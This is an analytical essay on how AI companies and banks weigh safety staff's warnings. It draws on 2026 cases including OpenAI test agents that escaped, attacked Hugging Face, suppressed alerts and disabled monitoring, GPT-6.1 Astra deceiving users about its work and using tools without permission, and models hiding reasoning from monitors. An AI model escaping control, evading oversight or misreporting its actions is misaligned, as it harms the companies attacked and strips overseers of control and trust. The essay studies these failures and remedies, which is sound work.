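| June 27 | A monitoring tool reports suspicious activity | On-call staff | Traced the cause and let the test continue |

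The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report* reports that nobody raised an alarm when the agents' behaviour was seen in May. Executives apparently never heard about that sighting, so they could not have discounted it. The failure to raise an alarm may also have made the June alert look less serious than it was, because on-call staff who had not heard about May would have thought the behaviour was new, when it had been going on for a month.

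The staff who responded to the June alert found that the activity was real and that agents were using the message board to move through the network, but they still decided that the test could go on. Disbelief was therefore not the reason the alert failed. OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, but it hasn't explained what the staff were thinking. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, complains that the company's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The staff may have thought the agents were harmless, worried about the schedule, or doubted that they had the authority to stop a test.

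### How closely the warnings match what went wrong

By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI also concluded in its technical report that guardrails it applies to systems already in use would have detected the incident as unsafe. So it had suitable monitoring but was not applying it to these tests. In this respect the emails match the attack well, because the employees had complained about more or less this problem.

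The emails, as the Times describes them, don't seem to have contained a prediction that agents would break out and attack another company. Better monitoring might not have been enough, because it would have helped only if the agents had not interfered with it and somebody had been prepared to act on its alerts. In June a tool raised the alarm, and people kept the test running. OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally could suppress alerts and switch monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

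A reporter who looks for a warning after a disaster will usually find one, because somebody in a large company will have warned about almost everything. But in these emails, the employees identified a particular control that later failed, which is harder to attribute to luck than a general complaint that the company was moving too fast.

Other complaints about security at OpenAI are much older. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, draws on five people familiar with the matter. They said staff had been raising concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, including to top leaders and the board. The staff argued that lax controls made it easy for outsiders, including foreign governments, to obtain sensitive information about the company's technology. For example, anyone with access to the code could see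 the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate places with strict controls.

These complaints match the July attack less well, because the staff were worried about intruders and the attack came from OpenAI's own AI agents escaping. They better fit a case from October 2026, when federal authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Still, weak internal controls can help an AI agent as well as a spy. Axios reported that the agents, once loose inside OpenAI's systems, were able to read 956 stored secrets.

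Some of the staff who complained came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security, though they were inferring its motives. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, similarly wrote on X that AI leaders in general "can't sacrifice velocity for security". If they are right, management overrode the staff's warnings for years. The engineer's arrest and the July attack don't show whether management had believed the danger was real.

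### Outside researchers were also turned away at first

Outsiders also had trouble getting OpenAI's attention. In July 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron told the company that they had found a way into its systems. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI first questioned their methods, and Stuckey complained in a shared Slack channel about how far they had gone to demonstrate the flaw. One researcher said it felt as though the company was angry with them. Stuckey later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500.

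In September the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security and privacy, reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private conversations on a compromised device. The report sat unprocessed in OpenAI's official bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding faults. Then Patrick Wardle, an analyst at the foundation, contacted Stuckey and friends at OpenAI directly. They responded promptly and the report went to the right engineers. The company fixed the flaw and paid $500.

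These cases suggest that the problem went beyond OpenAI's attitude to its own safety staff. But OpenAI could still have discounted the warnings because of the senders' role, since finding fault is also a security researcher's job. A company that receives many worthless bug reports could easily start treating everyone who sends one as a habitual objector.

Nobody has tested whether companies respond differently to the same warning from different sources, but Wardle's experience comes closer than most to such a test. His team's finding got no results through the bounty programme, but it did when he took it to people he knew. They may have trusted him more, or he may have skipped a long queue. If the queue was the cause, OpenAI needed more people to read reports, and greater respect for the researchers would have changed little.

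A backlog seems a less likely explanation in Hacktron's case, because somebody read the report and was annoyed by it. The case ended in an apology and a payment, perhaps because a flaw is hard to disbelieve for long once a researcher has demonstrated it.

### What OpenAI changed

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, told the Times that the company takes every security concern seriously, has internal channels for reporting them and acts immediately on flaws that outsiders find. Wardle's account contradicts the last claim. Pusateri also said that OpenAI recognised it had to improve faster and had slowed some of its AI development. Elana Widmann, another spokesperson, told Reuters that OpenAI is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security. In the reported remarks, neither spokesperson addressed why executives turned down the two employees.

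After the attack, OpenAI promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and much more computing power for monitoring what models write as they reason. In August Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, also moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the new safeguards would add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. The figure covers more than monitoring, but it suggests that the executives had reason to worry about the schedule, since what the employees wanted would probably have slowed the work. For comparison, experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

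OpenAI has given slightly different reasons for the new safeguards. On August 18 it told reporters that they were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Eight days later it wrote that it was strengthening safeguards in response to the incident and, separately, to the abilities of its next model. Neither explanation shows what executives believed before July. Unlike the reporter's questions that led Meta to change its rules, the Hugging Face attack was strong new evidence of danger as well as a scandal. It could have persuaded an executive who had doubted the employees, or given one who had believed them all along more to lose by going ahead.

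In late September OpenAI disclosed that its newest model had got past the safeguards added in the first round of changes and reached the internet, and that a review had found earlier cases nobody had noticed at the time. It then cancelled the model's release.

In November OpenAI announced further measures, including a planned security sprint in which its staff and researchers from a firm called Cathedral will use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in its defences. It also raised its rewards for outsiders, to a maximum of nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026). Larger rewards give researchers more reason to report what they find, but they don't ensure that anyone reads the reports.

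OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the change closest to the employees' complaint. According to EconoTimes' summary, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI now monitors models across most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involves tools. The company acknowledged that isolated test environments alone could not contain highly capable models. The two employees seem to have been right about what was missing.

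### California's lawsuit

Two days before that statement, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. A public-interest law nonprofit had already sued over the attack, arguing that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state argues that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably and could be destructive, deliberately removed protections while testing them, and put them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped.

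A court could find for the state whether OpenAI's executives disbelieved the employees, believed them and went ahead, or never heard about the sighting in May, because foreseeability usually depends on what a reasonable company should have expected. The allegation that OpenAI "knowingly" developed models without adequate safeguards is closer to saying that executives believed the warnings and went ahead. These are still allegations, written by one side's lawyers.

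Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed similar incidents, so it is fair to object that OpenAI is the only defendant. The reply is weaker on whether OpenAI should have foreseen the danger, because a danger that every lab faces should be easier to foresee. But Anthropic and Meta disclosed their incidents only in the weeks after the attack, so those disclosures can't show what OpenAI should have known in the spring.

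According to Xinhua, OpenAI told the state's investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. Internal emails like those of the two employees would be far more useful for finding out why the warnings failed, and a court could order OpenAI to produce them.

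Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. The state also seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. Courts can count violations differently, as New Mexico's jury did with Meta.

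## Models that were held back on safety grounds

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back work on a model and gave safety as the reason. Safety staff had the same job in these cases as in the failures, so their job alone can't explain why companies went ahead in some cases and waited in others.

| What the company held back | Who raised the concern | Standard it applied | Who decided | Length of delay |
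|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training at OpenAI, August | OpenAI hasn't said | A published threshold for cybersecurity, and new security rules | OpenAI hasn't said | Two weeks, with no end date for the largest run |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Researchers testing the model | An unpublished "bar" for safety | OpenAI hasn't said | Release cancelled |
| Anthropic's next model, November | Anthropic hasn't said | A higher standard that it had just set itself | Anthropic hasn't said, but its chief executive announced it | At least six weeks |

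### OpenAI's training pause

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's statement of August 18, attributes the company's slowdown to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a model at that level can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The framework requires safeguards for such a model during development as well as before release.

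OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while staff strengthened its research systems and extended monitoring. Its largest planned run stayed on hold. The company dates its finding about Astra to August 7. If the two weeks were over by August 18, the pause began by August 4, before that finding, so the attack looks like the more likely trigger. But early test results could have worried staff before anyone reached a formal conclusion.

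The statement also sets a new rule for alerts. When the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, on-call staff confirmed that an alert was real but let the test continue. The new rule calls for a pause even when staff are unsure whether an alert is real, so the person who raises the alarm no longer has to persuade colleagues first.

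OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after the finding. It went first to a limited set of organisations, and only a small group of trusted testers got access to its strongest cybersecurity abilities. Reaching the threshold slowed and restricted the release but did not prevent it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Zeff (2026) reported on September 28, in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because of concerns researchers raised during internal testing. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

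*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) calls this a delay, while *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) says that OpenAI would not release the model. Cancellation seems more accurate, since OpenAI told Zeff it would work on the safety of later models instead. The week before, OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation.

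OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of the company acting on a warning from people whose job was to look for faults. It had not acted on testers' concerns about the flattering update in 2025, when they had only a feeling that something was off. This time they had test results that anyone at the company could compare with the previous model's. OpenAI held the model back even though it was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

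Still, it gave up less than it might have. Customers already had a new model, GPT-6 Astra, which had been out for only 25 days. An agent that misreports its own work is also a bad product, so even a manager with no interest in safety could have had doubts about selling it.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit but objects that a private business should not be making this decision. The objection has some force because the company has not said what score would have been good enough. Outsiders can't tell whether the model failed a fixed test or executives chose caution a day before a White House meeting about AI safety.

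### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the files that anyone stealing the model would need. The delay follows from his argument in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that companies should slow down. He considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not get there first and because the benefits are great. Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision, in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

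Anthropic waited because it decided that the next generation needed a higher standard and judged that it fell short, not because it found that a model had crossed an existing line. That makes the case hard to use as a test of how executives treat warnings. Amodei doesn't say whether safety staff asked for the delay, and it may have been his own idea.

He denies that an incident prompted this delay, but it was not Anthropic's first that autumn. The company had paused some training by the start of September after hacks by AI agents, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Money may also have influenced the decision. Anthropic had gone public 11 days before the announcement and raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Having new shareholders was a reason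 not to slow down, but the $81 billion also made a six-week delay easier to afford.

### What differed from the failures

A threshold fixed in advance can explain only part of the August case and none of the others. OpenAI has not published a pass mark for deception, and Anthropic changed its standard shortly before applying it. Written rules have also failed to prevent harm elsewhere. Washington Mutual kept making exceptions to its lending policy, and Meta's chatbot standards permitted the conduct that its safety staff had objected to. A threshold does settle beforehand what kind of result should worry executives, so a safety officer doesn't have to argue that point later. Someone still has to decide whether a test has produced such a result and what to do about it.

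Measurable evidence helped with GPT-6.1 Astra, but it isn't always enough to make managers act. Washington Mutual's fraud investigators also had precise figures, and the managers who received them did nothing.

The attack on Hugging Face in July probably mattered more. All three decisions came after it, and none of the failures followed so soon after a public disaster of the same kind.

That timing also makes these cases a weaker test of whether executives trust their safety staff. Suppose the attack raised a manager's estimate of the chance that a launch is dangerous from 5% to 15%. In the worked example, waiting was worthwhile above 10%, so the manager should now wait even if nobody warns or if they completely discount a warning. Only an all-clear from the careful officer, which would lower the estimate to about 2%, would justify going ahead. A manager with a severe role discount could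 therefore have made the same decision in August 2026 as a manager with none.

The companies also gave up fairly little by waiting. Two of the three delays affected training, months before any customer would have noticed, and the third affected a model whose predecessor was less than a month old. By contrast, Killinger at Washington Mutual would have had to give up a growth strategy he had presented to the board.

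### Concern outside the safety teams

By the summer of 2026, fear of the pace of AI development was common well beyond safety staff. The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published that July, has 1,386 signatories from the leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. Of the twenty people listed first on the letter's website, only two have a job title that mentions safety, alignment or risk. The website evidently puts famous names first, so these twenty don't show how many of the other 1,366 work on safety, but an executive would find it hard to dismiss the concerns of those twenty as coming only from safety staff.

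The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They did not ask their employers to stop anything. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down unilaterally within five months, though only by weeks. An executive gives up much less by signing a letter about everyone's conduct than by holding back a product, so the signatures are better evidence that the signatories believe the letter than that they would act on it.

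Researchers also have bargaining power. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that a small group of scientists is so scarce that companies offer some of them hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must put safety first to keep such people. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees also say they helped push the company towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company bases its policy positions on what it sees in its own technology.

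If the investor is right, a company may act on a warning it doesn't believe because it would lose too many good researchers by ignoring it. To outsiders, this would look like trust in its safety staff. An ordinary safety officer who is easy to replace has no such leverage and could be no better off. OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Wang the day before Curi's article appeared.

Curi's examples mostly concern politics, including a Pentagon deal that researchers at Anthropic complicated. Staff seem less satisfied about training and releases. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that many employees no longer thought the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely, and that some wanted companies to stop training new ones. Researchers said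 that advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Several employees thought executives underestimated how severe the risks had become.

That seems at odds with Samuel Marks's remark in September that the most senior people at Anthropic were the most worried. Neither claim gives numbers, and Mills does not say which company's executives these employees meant. Both could be right, since someone can fear AI in general without fearing the newest model. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson cited the delay in pretraining and added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". That caution applies to all three cases, because holding back a release does not stop a model from misbehaving inside the company.

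### When caution is misplaced

The best-known example of caution that now looks excessive is GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several fluent paragraphs. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only a much smaller version, because it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It called the decision an experiment and said it wanted to give researchers time to discuss when such models should be public. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

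Many researchers were unimpressed. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making its work harder to reproduce. That August, two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, trained and released their own copy of the full model, so anyone determined to misuse it had to wait only six months. OpenAI had expected that others could do this but thought a short head start was still worthwhile.

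Some people still hold GPT-2 against those who worked on it. In June 2026, after Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to pause AI development, the blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) recalled that "these are the folks" who had worried about a model that now seems quaint. Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei was at OpenAI in 2019 and was one of GPT-2's authors. The blogger conceded that they might be right this time, but found it convenient for a company taking in billions of dollars to want its competitors to pause.

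One false alarm is only weak evidence that the person who raised it objects out of habit. In the worked example, about 68% of the careful officer's warnings came before safe launches, compared with about 94% of the habitual objector's. Those are the fair figures to compare because people remember GPT-2 for OpenAI's warning about it. Learning that a remembered warning was false therefore multiplies the odds that its source is a habitual objector by 94/68, or only about 1.4. To learn more, a critic would also have to count the forgotten models that the same people released without any alarm.

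Needlessly delaying a useful technology does real harm. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, makes this point in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay in which he first called for a slowdown. OpenAI wrote that its new security rules had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Some of that was presumably safety research, although OpenAI moved safety work to the new systems first.

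A delay can also achieve very little. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or roughly 5% to 7% of its length. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, explains that Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

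Anthropic's other experiment, waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop later ones, would have a larger effect. Lifland expects that following this rule from now on would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's forecasting model and found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates depend on the forecasting model's assumptions, so their rough agreement doesn't independently confirm either one.

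Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was measuring what Anthropic gives up, while Lifland was measuring how much time the world gains. Neither measured improvements in security and alignment, which were Amodei's stated purpose for the delay. If Anthropic starts in January with weights that are much harder to steal, the six weeks were worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later than they would have without the delay. But if its protection is much the same, it has lost time against its rivals for very little benefit.

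### Why a heeded warning is hard to score

When a company heeds a warning, it loses the chance to learn whether the warning was right. Nobody will find out what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done with millions of users. For the same reason, the careful officer in the worked example, who reviewed 2,000 launches, would have a very different record at a company that heeded warnings than at one that ignored them.

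| What the record shows | Company ignores every warning | Company heeds every warning |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings followed by harm | 90 | 0 |
| Warnings followed by a smooth launch | 190 | 0 |
| Harmful launches without a warning | 10 | 10 |

The officer is equally good at both companies, but at the one that always listens, the record contains 280 delays, ten missed disasters and no warnings that events proved right. The habitual objector would look better there, with only five missed disasters, unless somebody also counted the 1,615 delays. An executive who saw such a record could easily decide that the safety staff cause delays and still miss things, and start to discount their warnings. A company that has heeded more of its warnings has less evidence to counter that impression.

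A company could test whether its staff's warnings are right by launching a random sample of the models they warn about, but that would be reckless if the harm might be severe. GPT-2 is unusual because OpenAI eventually released the model it had held back, so people could see that little harm followed. Sometimes further testing gives a partial answer. In early August OpenAI thought that Astra might be Critical, and by September it had classified the model that way. The classification supports the staff who made the first judgement, though it came from the same company using its own definition.

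A company can also score its safety staff on claims it can check without launching the model, such as whether GPT-6.1 Astra deceived people more often than its predecessor. That score would leave out how much harm the deception would have done, which an executive has to weigh against the downsides of a delay.

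## Changes to structure and law that could make warnings count

Since 2008, bank regulators have written rules against much of what went wrong at Washington Mutual and HBOS, and lawmakers have recently begun writing some for AI companies. Some of these rules help warnings reach the people in charge. Others protect the employee who gave the warning or make it riskier for an executive to override it. Very few would make anyone more likely to believe a warning, which is what correcting a role discount requires.

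### Access to the board

Washington Mutual's managers took Cathcart off the board's agenda, and Killinger later fired him. The Basel Committee, a group of international bank supervisors, addressed both problems in *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015). Under the principles, as restated in the committee's *Corporate governance* (2026), a chief risk officer should report directly to the board or its risk committee and be able to meet it without executives present. Any dismissal should need the board's approval. If a chief risk officer is removed, the bank should announce it and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

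Under these rules, Killinger would have needed the directors' consent to fire Cathcart, and they would presumably have asked why. The bank would also have had to explain the firing to the regulator, whose staff already had Cathcart's loss figures.

The board should approve the chief risk officer's budget too. With a similar rule, OpenAI's directors might have learned how little of its promised computing power the superalignment team was reportedly getting.

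The principles are only guidance, which each country applies as it sees fit. The Central Bank of Bahrain (2018) made the conditions on dismissal binding. Luxembourg's regulator has enforced a similar condition against a bank that dismissed its CRO without asking the board first, according to Delano's *CSSF fines RBC Investor Services €120,000*. A €120,000 fine wouldn't deter a large bank determined to dismiss someone, though the publicity might.

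In draft rules of June 2026, the Reserve Bank of India (2026) proposed that chief risk officers serve at least three years and meet the board or its committee every quarter without the chief executive. A compulsory meeting seems better than a right to ask for one, because an officer can attend a routine session without alerting the chief executive that something is wrong, as requesting a private one would.

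Under the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's guidelines for large banks (OCC, 2023), risk staff should tell the board about significant cases in which their assessment differs from the chief executive's. If OpenAI had a similar rule, its Safety Advisory Group would have to tell the board's Safety and Security Committee about every serious disagreement with the chief executive.

The bank studies described earlier give only mixed support for such rules. Access to the board also doesn't help when the board wants the same thing as the chief executive. HBOS, for example, kept growing after its directors heard from Moore in person.

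### Three lines of defence

Many companies divide the work of controlling risk into three lines of defence. Business units own the risks they take, a risk function advises and challenges them, and internal audit checks both and answers to the board. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI company could apply this model. Research and product leads would be responsible for the risks of their own projects, under the executive in charge of research or products. The chief risk officer would report to the chief executive and the board's risk committee. When Schuett wrote, neither the big technology companies nor the smaller AI laboratories seemed to have adopted the model, although the big companies had internal auditors.

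Internal audit could have helped before the attack on Hugging Face. Under the OCC's guidelines, a bank's auditors keep a complete inventory of its activities and assess the risks of each. An auditor with such an inventory might have noticed that nobody was properly monitoring OpenAI's tests, and executives would not have had to rely solely on the two employees who complained. Someone would still have had to decide that fixing the gap was worth a delay.

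The model is popular, but the evidence for it is poor. In a 2015 survey of more than 14,000 internal auditors that Schuett cites, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. Yet Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk. There is a little evidence for internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 German multinationals, managers whose units had been audited perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units, but the survey was small and measured only perceptions.

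Schuett also collects the criticisms. Risk staff can be too close to the people who make the money, or lack the expertise to challenge them, and may not realise that they see only what the business chooses to show them. Another criticism, in the words of Davies and Zhivitskaya, two scholars of the model, is that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". This resembles the moral licensing that sociologists suspected at banks that had appointed CROs. Schuett thinks the objections are serious but don't justify abandoning the model, and that companies should ask how to run it well. For AI companies, expertise is probably the smaller problem, since many safety staff are strong researchers. Independence looks harder to secure. OpenAI, for example, moved the team that judged ChatGPT's personality into the group that trains the models.

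### Personal liability

Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards complained that bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. "A buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere", it wrote. Its work led to the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in 2016.

The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes a system in which regulators approve people for the most senior posts. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities and must take reasonable steps to control the part of the business it covers. If something goes wrong there, the regulator can ask what the manager knew and did, and can fine the manager personally. A warning that the manager received but didn't answer can then be evidence against them.

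The threat of a personal penalty mostly makes managers less willing to override warnings. One manager in the worked example believed the careful officer's 32% risk estimate but launched anyway, because serious harm seemed only twice as bad as a delay. If the threat of a penalty made harm seem four times as bad, waiting would be better at any risk above 25%, and the manager would heed the same warning.

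Liability could also make warnings less useful. A manager who fears a written record may prefer to hear bad news by phone, or not at all. Risk officers may start warning to protect themselves. If the careful officer began warning before 95% of dangerous launches and 50% of safe ones, a warning would raise the estimated risk only from 5% to about 9%. If harm were ten times as bad as a delay, the manager would then be right to discount the warning and launch.

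In the PRA's survey, 94% of senior managers said the regime had changed behaviour for the better. The PRA admits that a survey of firms it regulates should be interpreted with care. It also cites an independent survey of bank employees, in which the share who agreed that their senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This modest improvement may have had another cause.

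Penalties have been rare. In about four and a half years, firms told the PRA of only 16 cases of disciplining a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules, out of roughly 7,850 senior posts. According to JD Supra's *Former Chief Executive of Bank Fined*, a fine of £118,808 against the former head of Wyelands Bank was only the third successful case against a senior manager under those rules. The threat of a penalty may still deter other managers from breaking them.

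In *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the UK government aims to halve the regime's regulatory burden while keeping individual accountability. It plans to let firms make some senior appointments without prior approval, and to leave the details of the written statements to the regulators. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) also found a widespread wish to streamline the regime without losing its benefits, so even firms that complain about the paperwork don't seem to want to abolish it.

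California's AI safety law imposes fines on companies but not on their executives. If AI executives were personally liable, it would be harder to judge whether they had taken reasonable steps than it is in banking. Mortgage lenders have fairly settled standards for this, but AI researchers still disagree about which safeguards work.

### Power to stop a release

On paper, the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can require safeguards and halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. The terms on which Delaware's attorney general let OpenAI restructure in October 2025 confirmed this power. It would cover a case like the 2025 update that flattered users, which crossed none of those thresholds.

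It isn't clear whether the committee has ever used the power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, declined to tell the Associated Press in late 2025 whether it had. OpenAI hasn't said who cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. A committee can influence decisions without using its veto, since executives may hold back a model they expect it to reject, but outsiders couldn't distinguish such a committee from one that approves everything. A power over releases would also have been little use against the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing.

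Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead, they had to send their evidence and any internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. This is close to the OCC's rule, because critical comments from staff would reach the directors before the launch. Jared Kaplan, who became the officer in 2024, was also a co-founder and the chief science officer. Those roles would make it hard to dismiss Kaplan as someone who warns for a living, but they also gave Kaplan more reason than most to want the models released.

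The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework leaves these decisions to internal bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council. This gives its safety researchers access to senior people, but not to anyone independent of them.

The Basel Committee notes that a bank's chief risk officer (CRO) who approves a loan may later have to criticise it, and that some banks therefore let the CRO veto loans but not approve them. The Reserve Bank of India's draft gives the CRO no vote. If executives want to take a risk against the CRO's advice without adequate safeguards, the decision passes to the next level of authority and the board is told.

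The Indian approach might suit AI companies that refuse to give safety staff a veto for fear that they will block everything. The safety staff couldn't stop a launch, but their objection would move the decision from the executive keenest on the launch to the next level up. An alarmist who sent up every launch would quickly exhaust everyone's patience, which is a reasonable check on the power. The approach is weak where the chief executive is a founder who makes the final decision and the board rarely objects, because there is no effective level above the founder.

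### Remedies aimed at the role discount

None of these arrangements changes what an executive thinks when the safety team says it is worried again. Six other ideas might, and AI companies have publicly tried only two of them.

| Remedy | Nearest example elsewhere | Public example at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds fixed in advance | Banks' risk limits | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
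| A written answer to each warning | The US State Department's Dissent Channel | None |
| Scored forecasts | Banks' checks of risk estimates against results | None |
| Rotation between safety and product jobs | Some banks | None |
| Review with the author's role hidden | Academic journals | None |
| Published internal dissent | Judges' dissenting opinions | Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report |

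People who agree on a limit before a test don't yet know whose product will exceed it. The Basel Committee wants banks to decide in advance how much risk they will accept and what they will do if they exceed that limit. It also says any exemption should go to the board.

A threshold works only for dangers that somebody anticipated, and OpenAI had not set one for flattery. Executives may also come to treat every result below a threshold as safe, which would make it even harder for a tester with an unfamiliar worry to persuade them. The Delaware terms guard against this by letting OpenAI's committee act on models within the thresholds. Companies can also change their thresholds.

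A company could require safety staff to put warnings in writing, and require whoever decides on the launch to reply in writing before going ahead. The decider would have to say either that they disbelieve the warning, and which part of the evidence they doubt, or that they accept the evidence but are overriding the warning, and what outweighs it. Dismissing a warning because "the safety team always says this" would also look much worse in a signed memo than in a meeting.

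Since 1971, US diplomats have been able to disagree with a policy through the State Department's Dissent Channel. The department's planning staff is supposed to send them a substantive reply, usually within 30 to 60 days. But the planners usually aren't the people who made the policy, so diplomats won't learn much from the reply about why the policymakers said no. An AI company could easily delegate its replies to safety staff's warnings in the same way, to its lawyers or perhaps to one of its own models.

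At Meta, a written reply might have given a reason in place of "stating Mark decision," though it wouldn't necessarily have changed the decision. The main benefit would come later, because outsiders need a record of warnings and replies to tell whether a company discounted a warning or overrode it. Companies that expect lawsuits will dislike the idea for that reason.

**Scored forecasts.** A company could ask safety and product staff the same checkable question before each release, for instance whether outsiders will report a working attack of a certain kind within 30 days. It could then compare them by the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting:

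Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Suppose the attack appears after two of ten releases.

| Forecaster | Forecast for the two | Forecast for the other eight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful safety officer | 60% | 20% | 0.06 |
| Someone who always says 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Optimistic product lead | 5% | 5% | 0.18 |
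| Habitual objector | 80% | 80% | 0.52 |

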